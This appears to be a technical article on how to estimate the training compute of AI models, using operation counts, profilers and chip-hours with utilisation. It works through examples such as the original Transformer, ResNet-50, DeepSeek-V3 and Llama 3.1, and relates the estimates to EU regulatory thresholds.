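The compute needed for frozen weights also depends on where they are in the model. When Meta added speech to Llama 3, it trained an encoder that turns sound into inputs for the language model and left the language model unchanged. The gradients had to pass back through the whole language model to reach the encoder, so each frozen weight required four FLOP. If a developer instead trains only a new layer at the end of a frozen model, the backward pass can stop at that layer, and each frozen weight requires two FLOP.

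Using less compute per pass through the data does not always reduce total training compute. In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) gave parts of a translation model random weights and froze them before training the rest. Freezing the feed-forward blocks fixed about half of the parameters, which cuts the average coefficient from 6 to about 5. But the model needed 26 passes through the data instead of 19, so by the rule it took about 15% more compute to train than the ordinary model.

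Convolutional networks, which many image models use, break the rule in the opposite direction. A convolutional layer has small filters that slide across the image, and it uses the same weights again at every position. Epoch AI therefore recommends counting two FLOP per connection instead of per parameter. For a layer with D filters of K by K pixels, C input channels (such as the red, green and blue of a photograph) and an output of H' by W' positions, the forward pass takes

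FLOP = 2 x K^2 x C x D x H' x W'

Epoch AI's guide includes an example of a convolutional layer with 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, five input channels and an output of 200 by 200 positions. The layer has only 2,000 weights but uses each one 40,000 times. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes 1.6 x 10^8 FLOP.

The guide gives 1.024 x 10^12, which is 6,400 times too high. Its table starts from the correct formula, but the worked example squares the height and width of the image instead of the filter size. The layer is part of a larger model that processes sequences of 20 images, and the error carries into the guide's total for the whole training run, 7.9 x 10^18 FLOP. The correct formula would give about 1.1 x 10^16, most of it from a different layer. The Epoch AI documentation repeats the faulty formula in its table of layers, so anyone counting operations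 for an image model should use the version with K^2.

The rule requires the number of tokens the model processed, which is the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of epochs, or passes through it. Developers often mix sources and repeat them unequally, which makes the size of the dataset a poor guide to compute. During its training on 1.4 trillion tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the main collection of web pages 1.24 times, but saw only 13% of the code from GitHub. The 1.4 trillion already includes this repetition, so multiplying it by a number of epochs would count the repetition twice.

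### The original Transformer, layer by layer

When a paper describes the architecture but the rule's assumptions may not hold, an estimator can count operations layer by layer. Epoch AI demonstrates this on the larger of the two translation models in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. The example contains a mistake, and the check meant to confirm the result happens to hide it.

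The model has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation, with six layers each. An encoder layer has one attention block and one feed-forward block. A decoder layer also has these, plus a second attention block that uses the encoder's output. In total, the model has 18 attention blocks and 12 feed-forward blocks. The width is 1,024, and each feed-forward block expands it to 4,096 and reduces it back to 1,024, which takes 2 x 2 x 1,024 x 4,096 = 1.7 x 10^7 FLOP per token.

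Each attention block is divided into 16 heads, which work side by side. A head produces a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. A final matrix then combines the results of all the heads into 1,024 numbers. Epoch AI assumes sentences of 20 tokens and calculates the cost of a block per token as

2 x 16 x (64 x 192 + 20 x 128 + 64 x 1,024) = 2.6 x 10^6 FLOP

In the brackets, the first product is the compute for producing the query, key and value (3 x 64 = 192 numbers), the second is for comparing tokens, and the third is for the final matrix. The output layer, with an assumed vocabulary of 30,000, adds 2 x 1,024 x 30,000 = 6.1 x 10^7 FLOP. A full forward pass takes 3.1 x 10^8 FLOP per token. Multiplying this by three to include the backward pass, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives Epoch AI's total of 6.97 x 10^18 FLOP.

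The mistake is the first 64 in the brackets. It stands for the width of a head's input, and Epoch AI has set it equal to the width of the head's output, as if each head received only its own sixteenth of the token. Vaswani and colleagues define the matrices differently. In their model every head multiplies all 1,024 numbers. The calculation should be

2 x 16 x (1,024 x 192 + 20 x 128 + 64 x 1,024) = 8.5 x 10^6 FLOP

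| Part | Epoch AI's count | With the full input width |
|---|---|---|
| 18 attention blocks | 0.46 x 10^8 | 1.52 x 10^8 |
| 12 feed-forward blocks | 2.01 x 10^8 | 2.01 x 10^8 |
| Output layer | 0.61 x 10^8 | 0.61 x 10^8 |
| Forward pass, per token | 3.1 x 10^8 | 4.2 x 10^8 |
| Whole training run | 6.97 x 10^18 | 9.3 x 10^18 |

The corrected total is 34% higher. An error of this size would be within the margin for Epoch AI's database, where even a "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of three, but it would slightly exceed the 30% that the European Commission allows providers.

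Epoch AI checked its description of the architecture by counting the parameters in the same way. It got about 215 million, close to the 213 million that Vaswani and colleagues report, but two errors cancel out in that total. The narrow input leaves out 53 million parameters from the attention blocks. The count also includes separate vocabulary matrices for the source language, the target language and the output layer, whereas Vaswani and colleagues used one matrix for all three, with a vocabulary of about 37,000.

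| Part | Epoch AI's count | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 22 million | 75 million |
| Feed-forward blocks | 101 million | 101 million |
| Vocabulary matrices | 92 million | 38 million |
| Total | 215 million | 214 million |

Both totals agree with the published figure, but each component's share of the parameters shows which count is correct. Bogoychev trained the same architecture with a shared vocabulary of 36,000 and also reports 213 million parameters, 35% of them in attention and 47% in the feed-forward blocks. The corrected count gives the same percentages, while Epoch AI's count puts only 10% in attention.

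Checking the count against the short rule would also have revealed the problem. With 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens (25,000 x 300,000), the rule gives 9.6 x 10^18 FLOP, close to the corrected layer-by-layer count. Most of the remaining difference comes from Epoch AI's smaller vocabulary. With 37,000 entries, the layer-by-layer total rises to 9.7 x 10^18. The total in "Attention Is All You Need", estimated from chip time, is higher than any of these.

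However, the rule is easy to misapply here. Each batch contained about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. Source tokens pass mainly through the encoder and target tokens through the decoder, so each token uses roughly half of the model. Putting the combined 50,000 tokens into the rule therefore gives about twice the right answer.

### Parameters and tokens as trade secrets

A developer can count a model's operations before training begins, when there is nothing yet to measure. The count also shows how much each stage of training contributes to the total, so a developer can apply rules like the Commission's, which include some stages and leave out others. To allow this breakdown, Erben and colleagues would ask developers to record the architecture, the number of tokens and the typical text length for every stage.

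Outsiders rarely have these records. For most models the calculation needs only the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, but developers of closed models often publish neither. Erben and colleagues consider operation counts a useful check but prefer chip-hours as the main basis for regulation, partly because companies may treat their architecture and the size of their datasets as more sensitive than their use of hardware.

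If an outsider has to guess a model's active parameter count or number of training tokens, an error in either guess changes the compute estimate by the same factor. Suppose an outsider guesses that a closed model has 100 billion active parameters. With 15 trillion training tokens, its training compute would be 9 x 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With 30 trillion, it would be 1.8 x 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. If the model actually has 200 billion active parameters, the second figure doubles to 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP.

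## Measuring operations with a profiler

A profiler reads the size of every matrix from the model as it runs, so it cannot repeat the mistake in Epoch AI's count for the original Transformer, where a wrong dimension still gave a plausible total. But profilers make other errors, some far larger than that one.

The word "profiler" covers two kinds of software. A framework counter works inside the library that runs the model, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and calculates the FLOP that each of the model's operations requires from a formula. A hardware profiler reads counters that record the instructions the chip carries out, so it measures the operations actually executed. The two results are often within 10% or 15% of each other.

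### Framework counters

When a model multiplies two matrices, a framework counter looks up their sizes, applies the 2mkn rule and adds the result to a total. It automates the count on paper, using a separate formula for each type of operation it recognises, and the result does not depend on the chip.

Many framework counters cover only the forward pass, including fvcore, a library for PyTorch, and the profiler in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for training large models. According to DeepSpeed's *Flops Profiler*, the tool measures the forward pass's parameters, running time and floating-point operations. To include the backward pass, the user can multiply the operation count by three. A thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, discusses a counter that can measure the backward pass without this multiplier. PyTorch sends every low-level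 operation in both passes through a hook, a point where other software can step in, and the counter applies its formulas there.

A framework counter does not account for which algorithm the chip uses for an operation. A reply in the thread gives the example of convolutions, which some algorithms compute with fewer operations than the usual formula assumes. *Applying the Roofline Model for Deep Learning performance optimizations* (Czaja, Grygielski and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of running the same convolution on an Intel processor. The Winograd algorithm was the fastest, although it reached only about 32% of the processor's peak rate, while the better of the two direct versions reached 87%. A framework counter would give the same FLOP count for all three, but a hardware profiler would give a lower count for Winograd.

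### Hardware profilers

Puri's study for RAND used nvprof, an older NVIDIA profiler. Starting with the generation after the V100, NVIDIA moved this kind of profiling to a new tool, Nsight Compute. *Nsight Compute 2025.3* dropped support for the V100's generation, and the current version, 2026.4, has not restored it. Repeating Puri's measurements on a V100 therefore requires old software. Other makers' chips may lack FLOP counters altogether. According to AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, these counters are not available on all of the company's Instinct accelerators.

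Nsight Compute reports its counts for each kernel, a small program that the chip runs to do one job, such as multiplying two matrices. A single training step launches many kernels. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains that the chip can record only a limited number of counters at a time, so the profiler may have to run the same kernel several times. Before each repeat, it restores the memory that the kernel changed. It can instead rerun the whole program, but this works only if the program launches the same kernels every time.

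To get counts that hardware counters don't provide, the profiler inserts extra instructions into the kernel, which slows it down further, according to *Difference between thread_inst_executed metrics*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Running times measured this way are useless, so the estimator has to time the model separately.

Running time cannot replace the operation count either. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (Asperti, Evangelista and Marzolla, 2021) compared layers that each required 328 million FLOP. On the same graphics card, a dense layer took 6.4 milliseconds and a convolutional layer took 0.45 milliseconds.

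Profiling a whole training run is rarely practical. In *HPC AI500*, a benchmark for supercomputers, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that the profiler nvprof slowed their programs by a factor of hundreds. One program trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, at 2,624 images per second on eight V100 GPUs. The benchmark requires 90 passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, which would take about 12 hours at that speed, or 50 days if nvprof slowed the program by a factor of only 100. Jiang and colleagues therefore profiled a sample of the images and scaled up the result. This works because every training step does the same calculation on new data.

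### Taking a measurement

*Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for Nsight Compute and reports a test of it on DeepCAM, a network that finds extreme weather in climate images. The procedure also suits other models.

A sensible first step is to profile a calculation whose operation count is known. For example, multiplying two 4,096 x 4,096 matrices takes 1.37 x 10^11 FLOP. If the profiler reports half of that, it is counting each multiply-add as one operation. If it reports almost nothing, it is missing the operations run on tensor cores. Puri ran this kind of test on nvprof.

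The estimator then fixes the batch size, the input size (image size or text length), and the number format. Batch size and input size change the number of operations, and all three can change which kernels the software uses.

The model should process a few batches as a warm-up before the profiler starts recording, because software often does extra work at the start, such as trying several algorithms to find the fastest. Yang and colleagues used five warm-up batches. They ran the program once for each counter to keep the slowdown small, but TensorFlow could choose different algorithms in different runs, so the counts of additions and multiplications might have come from different algorithms. To prevent this, they used an Nvidia package that makes TensorFlow behave the same way every time. They also profiled only the training loop, which kept the program's setup out of the count.

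Nsight Compute has no single counter for FLOP. The estimator adds up the counts for all kernels:

FLOP = additions + multiplications + 2 x fused multiply-adds + tensor-core instructions x FLOP per instruction

A fused multiply-add is a multiplication and an addition that the chip performs as one instruction. The last factor in the formula depends on the chip and the number format. Yang and colleagues used 512 for the V100. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI models on small devices, used 2,048 for the newer RTX 3090. For the A100, counts in another thread on Nvidia's forum, *How to measure FLOPs of a cuda kernel function by using Nsight-Compute*, imply 4,096. The kernel names in that thread show that each instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-8 matrix, which takes 2 x 16 x 16 x 8 = 4,096 FLOP. Using the V100's factor for these instructions would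 miss seven-eighths of the operations. The thread also shows that newer versions of Nsight Compute can report tensor-core operations directly, which avoids the conversion.

The count may still include operations unrelated to the model. Czaja and colleagues removed them by running their test program twice, once in full and once with only data preparation, and subtracting the second count from the first. Subtraction also helps when a language model is too large for the available chip. Its layers are usually identical, so an estimator can profile one version with two layers and another with three. The difference between the counts is the number of operations in one layer, excluding the overhead, the embedding table and the output layer.

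Memory traffic is harder to measure than arithmetic. Nsight Compute counts the bytes moved at each level of a GPU's memory, from the small, fast caches next to the arithmetic units to the large main memory. On Intel processors, Czaja and colleagues first got figures that were much too low because their counters missed data that the processor fetched before the program requested it. They then measured at the memory controller, which handles all the traffic, so their counts also included traffic from every other program on the machine. They considered the results satisfactory only for calculations on more than a megabyte of data.

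### ResNet-50 counted in three ways

*AIPerf* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which presents another supercomputer benchmark, compares a framework counter, a hardware profiler and a count on paper for the same model. The table gives the FLOP needed to train ResNet-50 for one epoch, or one pass through ImageNet's training images.

| | TensorFlow's profiler | nvprof | Count on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
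| Forward pass | 9.97 x 10^15 | 1.02 x 10^16 | 1.00 x 10^16 |
| Backward pass | Not covered | 2.10 x 10^16 | 1.95 x 10^16 |
| Total | Not covered | 3.12 x 10^16 | 2.95 x 10^16 |
| Backward pass / forward pass | Not covered | 2.06 | 1.95 |

The three figures for the forward pass are within about 2% of each other. The measured ratio of 2.06 supports the usual assumption that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

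The nvprof total is 6% higher than the count on paper, and most of the difference is in the backward pass. The count on paper omits almost all backward operations outside the convolutions and the final dense layer. But the other layers account for only about 1% of the forward pass, so they would have to take about 13 times as many operations backward as forward to close the gap, which is implausible. Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference.

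The count on paper gives 23 billion FLOP per image, and the nvprof measurement gives 24 billion. Jiang and colleagues also report 23 billion from their own nvprof measurement, but the total and sample size they publish beside it, 2.88 x 10^15 FLOP for 12,800 images, imply 225 billion per image. Either the total or the sample size is probably wrong by a factor of ten. Comparing a measurement with a rough count on paper is an easy way to catch such errors.

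### Tests of profilers in 2021 and 2025

In 2021 Hobbhahn tested several profilers on 13 image classifiers, using an Nvidia P100. Four tools that count operations in the forward pass, including fvcore and PyTorch's profiler, nearly always agreed once Hobbhahn corrected for their different ways of counting multiply-adds.

A fifth method combined PyTorch's profiler with Nsight Systems, an Nvidia tool that records a timeline of the whole program, and it covered the backward pass too. It was unreliable because it gave some operations zero FLOP and counted others more than once, including one in the VGG13 network that it counted 16 times. The errors showed up when Hobbhahn changed the batch size. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many operations as a single image, but for some networks the measured count did not increase by that factor. After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, the backward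 pass took about twice as many operations as the forward pass in most networks.

Two networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet, seemed to use less than 4% of the chip's peak rate. Hobbhahn suspected that the profiler had miscounted their operations, but an estimate based on fvcore's count was also low, so miscounting by the profiler can't be the whole explanation. Prashanthi and colleagues found that a later version of MobileNet performed only 6.6 operations for every byte it moved, compared with 25 for ResNet-50, so the chip probably spends much of its time waiting for data.

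The 2021 results say little about today's profilers. When a reader asked about newer versions, Hobbhahn replied that the test had not been repeated.

In a more recent comparison, Prashanthi and colleagues calculated the number of operations in the forward pass of five models, then measured it with Nsight Compute over 20 batches. They had to use an RTX 3090 because the small devices they were studying lack some of the counters needed. The figures are in billions of FLOP per batch.

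| Model | Measured | Count on paper | Measured compared with paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image classifier) | 580 | 527 | +10% |
| MobileNetV3 (small image classifier) | 46.4 | 29.3 | +58% |
| YOLOv8n (object detector) | 545 | 566 | -4% |
| LSTM (older type of language model) | 0.80 | 0.75 | +7% |
| BERT Large (transformer) | 5,835 | 5,065 | +15% |

Prashanthi and colleagues traced the large gap for MobileNet to padding. The software divides matrices into fixed-size tiles and fills incomplete tiles with zeros. In most of MobileNet's blocks, the number of channels is small and not a multiple of the tile size, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic on zeros. When the researchers changed the number of channels in one layer to a multiple of the tile size, the gap for that layer fell below 6%.

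### Faults and how to spot them

Padding can distort a count much more than it did for MobileNet. The forum thread on the A100 compares Nsight Compute's count with the 2mkn rule for matrices with different numbers of rows, each multiplied by the same 5,120-by-6,912 matrix.

| Rows | Required FLOP | Executed FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 x 10^9 | 4.5 x 10^9 | 64 |
| 8 | 0.57 x 10^9 | 4.5 x 10^9 | 8 |
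| 64 | 4.5 x 10^9 | 4.5 x 10^9 | 1 |
| 65 | 4.6 x 10^9 | 9.1 x 10^9 | 2 |
| 128 | 9.1 x 10^9 | 13.6 x 10^9 | 1.5 |
| 256 | 18.1 x 10^9 | 18.1 x 10^9 | 1 |

The chip does the same amount of work for one row as for 64. According to a reply in the thread, the hardware and software support only certain matrix shapes and fill the rest with zeros. The result for 128 rows looks odd, but the software had switched to a kernel whose name gives a tile size of 96, and two such tiles hold 192 rows, or 1.5 times 128.

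A language model generating text for a single user multiplies its weights by one row at a time, while in training it processes thousands of rows together. Because of padding, scaling up a profile of single-user generation to estimate a training run could overestimate the compute by a factor of up to 64. Profiling several batch sizes reveals the problem, because the FLOP per token should stay the same but padding makes it fall as the batch grows.

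Counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two halves the result, and both conventions are common in research. Asperti and colleagues note that some authors define a FLOP as one fused multiply-add because modern processors execute it as a single instruction. DeepSpeed's profiler keeps separate totals for FLOP and multiply-adds, so a user can easily copy the wrong one. Czaja and colleagues checked their hardware counter with a few instructions written in assembly language, so they knew exactly what the processor would do. The counter correctly went up by two for each fused multiply-add and by one for each addition.

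Leaving out tensor core operations is a bigger error but easier to notice. Nsight Compute's counts of additions, multiplications and fused multiply-adds exclude the tensor cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication in 16-bit training. A total based on those counts alone would therefore miss almost all of the operations.

Framework counters can also miss custom kernels. Developers often combine several operations into one fused kernel to reduce memory traffic, especially in attention. If the counter has no formula for the new kernel, it adds zero. The resulting error grows with the length of the text. In Llama 3.1 405B, comparing tokens takes about 4% of the training FLOP at a context of 8,192 tokens and 40% at 131,072, so the omission would be hard to notice in a test on short texts. Profiling at two lengths reveals it, because the FLOP per token should rise with the length.

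Operation counts for mixture-of-experts models can be too high or too low. They are too high when the counter includes every parameter, or when it measures a simple version of the model that runs every expert on each token and discards most of the results. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, so its count could be about 18 times too high. To check for this error, the estimator can divide the forward FLOP per token by two and compare the result with the number of active parameters.

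Padding can inflate a hardware profiler's operation count for a mixture-of-experts model, even if only the selected experts run. Suppose 64 tokens reach a layer with 32 experts and each token goes to one expert. Each expert then receives two tokens on average, but the chip may pad each expert's matrix to 64 rows. A batch large enough to avoid padding in an ordinary model can be much too small for a mixture-of-experts model.

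A final check is to divide the FLOP by the running time and compare the result with the chip's peak rate, which it can't exceed. The peak rate has to be for the right number format. Jiang and colleagues report that ResNet-50 reached 105% of the peak when it trained partly in FP16. They had divided by the peak rate for FP32, which is much lower than that of the tensor cores.

### Activation recomputation

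An accurate hardware profiler can still overstate the compute that counts toward a regulatory threshold. With full activation recomputation, the chip repeats the whole forward pass and executes eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, or 33% more. A training run that requires 8 x 10^24 FLOP would then execute about 1.07 x 10^25. The profiler's figure would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk, although the European Commission does not count recomputation.

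Framework counters differ in whether they include recomputation. A tool that counts the forward pass once and multiplies by three gives six FLOP per parameter per token, whether or not the chip recomputes anything. A tool that logs every operation through PyTorch's hook also counts the recomputed operations and gives eight. Two people using framework counters could therefore get results a third apart for the same training step.

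A profile that separates the forward and backward passes can reveal full recomputation. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass during the backward pass, so the backward pass appears to take three times as many operations as the forward pass instead of twice as many. But very small batches can produce the same ratio, because updating the weights then takes a noticeable share of the operations. The surest test is to switch recomputation off and measure again, using a version with fewer layers if the model no longer fits into memory.

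Developers often recompute only part of the forward pass. If they repeat a fraction f of it, the chip executes about 6 + 2f FLOP per parameter per token, so repeating half of it adds 17%. An outsider who profiles a training step of an open model measures the operations executed under their own settings, which may differ from the developer's. For example, the outsider may need full recomputation because their chips have little memory, even if the developer used none. The number of required operations is the same in both cases, so it is a better basis for comparing models. An estimate of electricity use should count the operations executed under the developer's settings.

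### From one batch to a training run

Once the count for a batch is reliable, scaling it up takes one line:

training compute = FLOP per batch / examples per batch x examples processed in training

For a language model, the examples are tokens. In the ResNet-50 benchmark, each image takes 23 billion FLOP and training goes through 1.28 million images 90 times, for a total of about 2.6 x 10^18 FLOP. Jiang and colleagues' other benchmark, a network that detects extreme weather, takes 691 billion FLOP per image, 30 times as much. But it trains on only about 13,000 images, 50 times each, so its total is 4.5 x 10^17 FLOP, about a sixth of ResNet-50's.

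The formula assumes that every example takes the same amount of compute. This is true for images of a fixed size, but a token takes more compute in a longer text. Compute per token rises roughly linearly with text length, so measurements at two lengths are enough to predict the others. For Llama 3.1 405B, the count on paper gives about 2.5 x 10^12 FLOP per token at 8,192 tokens and 4.0 x 10^12 at 131,072. A line through these points gives 2.8 x 10^12 at 32,768 tokens. A measurement at a third length would show whether the line fits. Profiling only at 8,192 tokens and applying the result to training at 131,072 would miss more than a third of the compute.

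The weight update takes the same number of operations whatever the batch size, so it makes up a larger share of a profile when the batch is very small. Ren and colleagues count operations for batches of one image, where the update raises the backward pass of ResNet-50's dense layer from twice to three times as many operations as the forward pass. That layer accounts for less than 0.1% of the total, so the effect on the whole model is negligible.

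Large training runs also spread each batch over many chips, and a profile of one chip covers only that chip's share of the work. If all the chips do the same work on different examples, the estimator can multiply the count by the number of chips. If different chips hold different layers, the estimator has to profile a chip with each type of assignment, or measure the layers separately and add up the counts.

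When training has several stages, each needs its own profile because the text length and the types of passes may differ. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes answers using only forward passes, then trains on them using forward and backward passes. A developer can get the number of tokens in each stage from its logs, but an outsider has to rely on what the developer has published.

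## Estimating a training run from chip-hours and utilisation

When a developer has not published a model's size or its number of training tokens, an outsider may still know which chips it used and for how long. The chip-hour method turns those facts into FLOP:

training compute = chips x seconds x peak rate x utilisation

The first three factors give the number of operations the chips could have performed in theory, and utilisation is the fraction they achieved. Some developers publish chip-hours, which combine the number of chips and the running time in one figure. For example, 100 chips running for a day make 2,400 chip-hours.

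| Input | Where it comes from | If the developer has not published it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | Research papers, model cards, announcements and press reports about clusters | Estimate from similar runs; large ones usually last two to four months |
| Peak rate | The chip maker's datasheet, for the number format used in training | Guess the chip and format from the developer and the year |
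| Utilisation | Research papers | Assume a typical value, often 30% to 50% |

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's image generator ImageGPT. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. It did not give the number format, so Epoch AI assumes FP16, as a large company would probably have used it in 2020. The V100's peak rate is then 125 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is

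2,500 x 86,400 seconds x 125 trillion FLOP/s x 0.3 = 8.1 x 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation it would be 1.35 x 10^22. Only the V100-days come from OpenAI.

### Two definitions of utilisation

A 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model, distinguished two kinds of utilisation. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines them in much the same way. Both divide a number of operations per second by the peak rate of the chips:

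- Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) uses the operations that a forward and a backward pass require, however the software carries them out.
- Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) uses the operations that the chips execute, including activation recomputation.

The paper tested a 175-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s. When only a small part of the forward pass was repeated, a training step took 13.75 seconds, with an MFU of 51.4% and an HFU of 52.8%. With full recomputation, it took 18.13 seconds. The paper does not give the utilisation for that case, but the longer time implies an MFU of about 39%. HFU was about 52%, because the chips executed about a third more operations than the model required. The chips' arithmetic units were therefore about as busy as in the first test, with a quarter of their work being repetition.

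An estimate under the European Commission's rules must use model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), because those rules exclude recomputation. Using hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) for the slower test would make the result a third too high.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives enough data to calculate model FLOP utilisation (MFU). It reports that 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 3.16 million per second. At 250 billion FLOP per token, the chips performed 7.9 x 10^17 useful FLOP/s. Dividing this by their combined 16-bit peak of 2.03 x 10^18 FLOP/s gives an MFU of 39%.

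Zhao and colleagues also report an MFU of 43.7% for the same run. This higher value includes attention's comparisons of each token with later ones, which the model cannot use. Multiplying chip-hours by it would give a compute estimate 12% higher than the lower value does.

To calculate MFU, a developer must first count the model's operations. An outsider who multiplies chip-hours by a published MFU therefore mostly recovers that count. The result is an independent check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as a hardware profiler or other training runs.

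### Why chips fall short of their peak

Chips lose time whenever their arithmetic units wait for data. The data may come from the chip's own memory or from another chip, because large models and their training batches have to be spread over thousands of chips. In DeepSeek-V3, sending tokens to experts on other servers would have taken about as long as the calculations, so the developers arranged for most of this communication to happen during other calculations.

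Chips also wait for each other. When different chips hold different layers, those with later layers sit idle until the first results arrive from the earlier layers. This idle time took up about two seconds of DeepSeek-V3's 20-second training step.

Adding chips tends to lower utilisation further. Meta's MFU for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes to the smaller share of the batch that each group of chips received. Training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips adjusted their speed in the midday heat.

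The table lists some published values, all relative to the 16-bit peak. The ByteDance figure comes second-hand from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures.

| Model | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8,192-token context | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8,192-token context | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 131,072-token context | 16,384 H100s | 38% |
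| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39% |
| ByteDance, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Nvidia test, 1 trillion parameters | 512 A100s | 56% |

Epoch AI considers utilisation of 30% to 50% typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60%. Published values are scarce. In a separate analysis of 63 leading models released since 2018, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22. These estimates rose by about 10% a year, but the uncertainty range included zero growth.

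The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is different from MFU. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel was running on the chip, measured over periods of up to a second. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* returns the same figure from NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi. A kernel that spends most of its time waiting for memory counts the same as one that keeps the arithmetic units busy, so a chip can show 100% utilisation during a run with an MFU of 40%. Entering 100% in the formula would then make the estimate 2.5 times too high.

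### How the number format can mislead

DeepSeek-V3 shows that even an estimator who knows the number format can choose the wrong peak rate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million H800 hours for pre-training, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The short rule for counting operations gives

6 x 37 billion x 14.8 trillion = 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

Dividing this by 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.59 x 10^9 chip-seconds, gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. Its peak rate for the calculations used in training is the same as the H100's, at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers.

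| Operation count | Speed per chip | Utilisation, 16-bit peak | Utilisation, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule, 222 billion FLOP per token | 343 trillion FLOP/s | 35% | 17% |
| DeepSeek's count, 250 billion FLOP per token | 386 trillion FLOP/s | 39% | 19% |

DeepSeek's count is higher because it includes comparing tokens in attention. It gives a pre-training total of 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP.

An outsider who assumed a typical utilisation of 40% would estimate DeepSeek's training compute at 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak, which is nearly right. Using the 8-bit peak would give 7.6 x 10^24 FLOP, about twice the actual total, even though DeepSeek carried out most of the matrix multiplications in FP8.

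Typical utilisation figures come mostly from 16-bit training. FP8 can at best double the speed of the matrix multiplications that use it. DeepSeek kept attention, the output layer and some other parts in higher precision, and faster arithmetic does not shorten the time chips spend waiting for each other. Utilisation is therefore lower relative to the 8-bit peak than to the 16-bit peak in 16-bit training. An estimator has to use a utilisation figure calculated from the same peak rate as the estimate.

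When the number format is unknown, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit training on tensor cores if the chip has them. Otherwise it assumes ordinary FP16 for newer models on chips that benefit from it, and FP32 for the rest. It never assumes FP8. If DeepSeek had not published its format, Epoch AI would have used the chip's 16-bit peak and, with a typical utilisation, still produced a good estimate, even though DeepSeek used FP8.

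For older models, an unreported number format can make the estimate more uncertain. MedBERT's developers trained the model, a medical version of BERT, for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used tensor cores. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four. At the FP16 peak and 30% utilisation, the total would be 2.3 x 10^19 FLOP, and a quarter of that is 5.7 x 10^18. Epoch AI cites MedBERT as an example of an estimate that may belong in its "likely" category, which allows an error of a factor of ten.

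Datasheets can throw an estimate off by another factor of two. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for FP8. According to a footnote in an older datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), such figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it. The higher figures apply only to models in which half of the weights are zero, which is not the case in ordinary training. NVIDIA's instructions for benchmarking Llama 3.1 405B use 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for FP8.

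The figure of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second is both the 16-bit peak with sparsity and the 8-bit peak without it, so the two are easy to confuse. An outsider who used the listed FP8 peak of 3,958 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP, which is four times the actual total and above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The exact version of the chip also matters. In the older datasheet, the H100 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot has a peak rate 20% lower than the version for large servers.

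### What the chip-hours include

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model and 39.3 million for all three models in the family. The technology site Notebookcheck attributed all 39.3 million to the 405B model, overstating its chip-hours by 27%.

An estimate can also be too low. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes the run as 16,384 chips over 54 days, which comes to 21.2 million chip-hours. This is 31% too few, because Meta had reported the 54 days as a snapshot of a longer run. The size of the cluster would also have been a poor guide, because Meta used at most about 16,000 of the cluster's 24,000 chips for this model.

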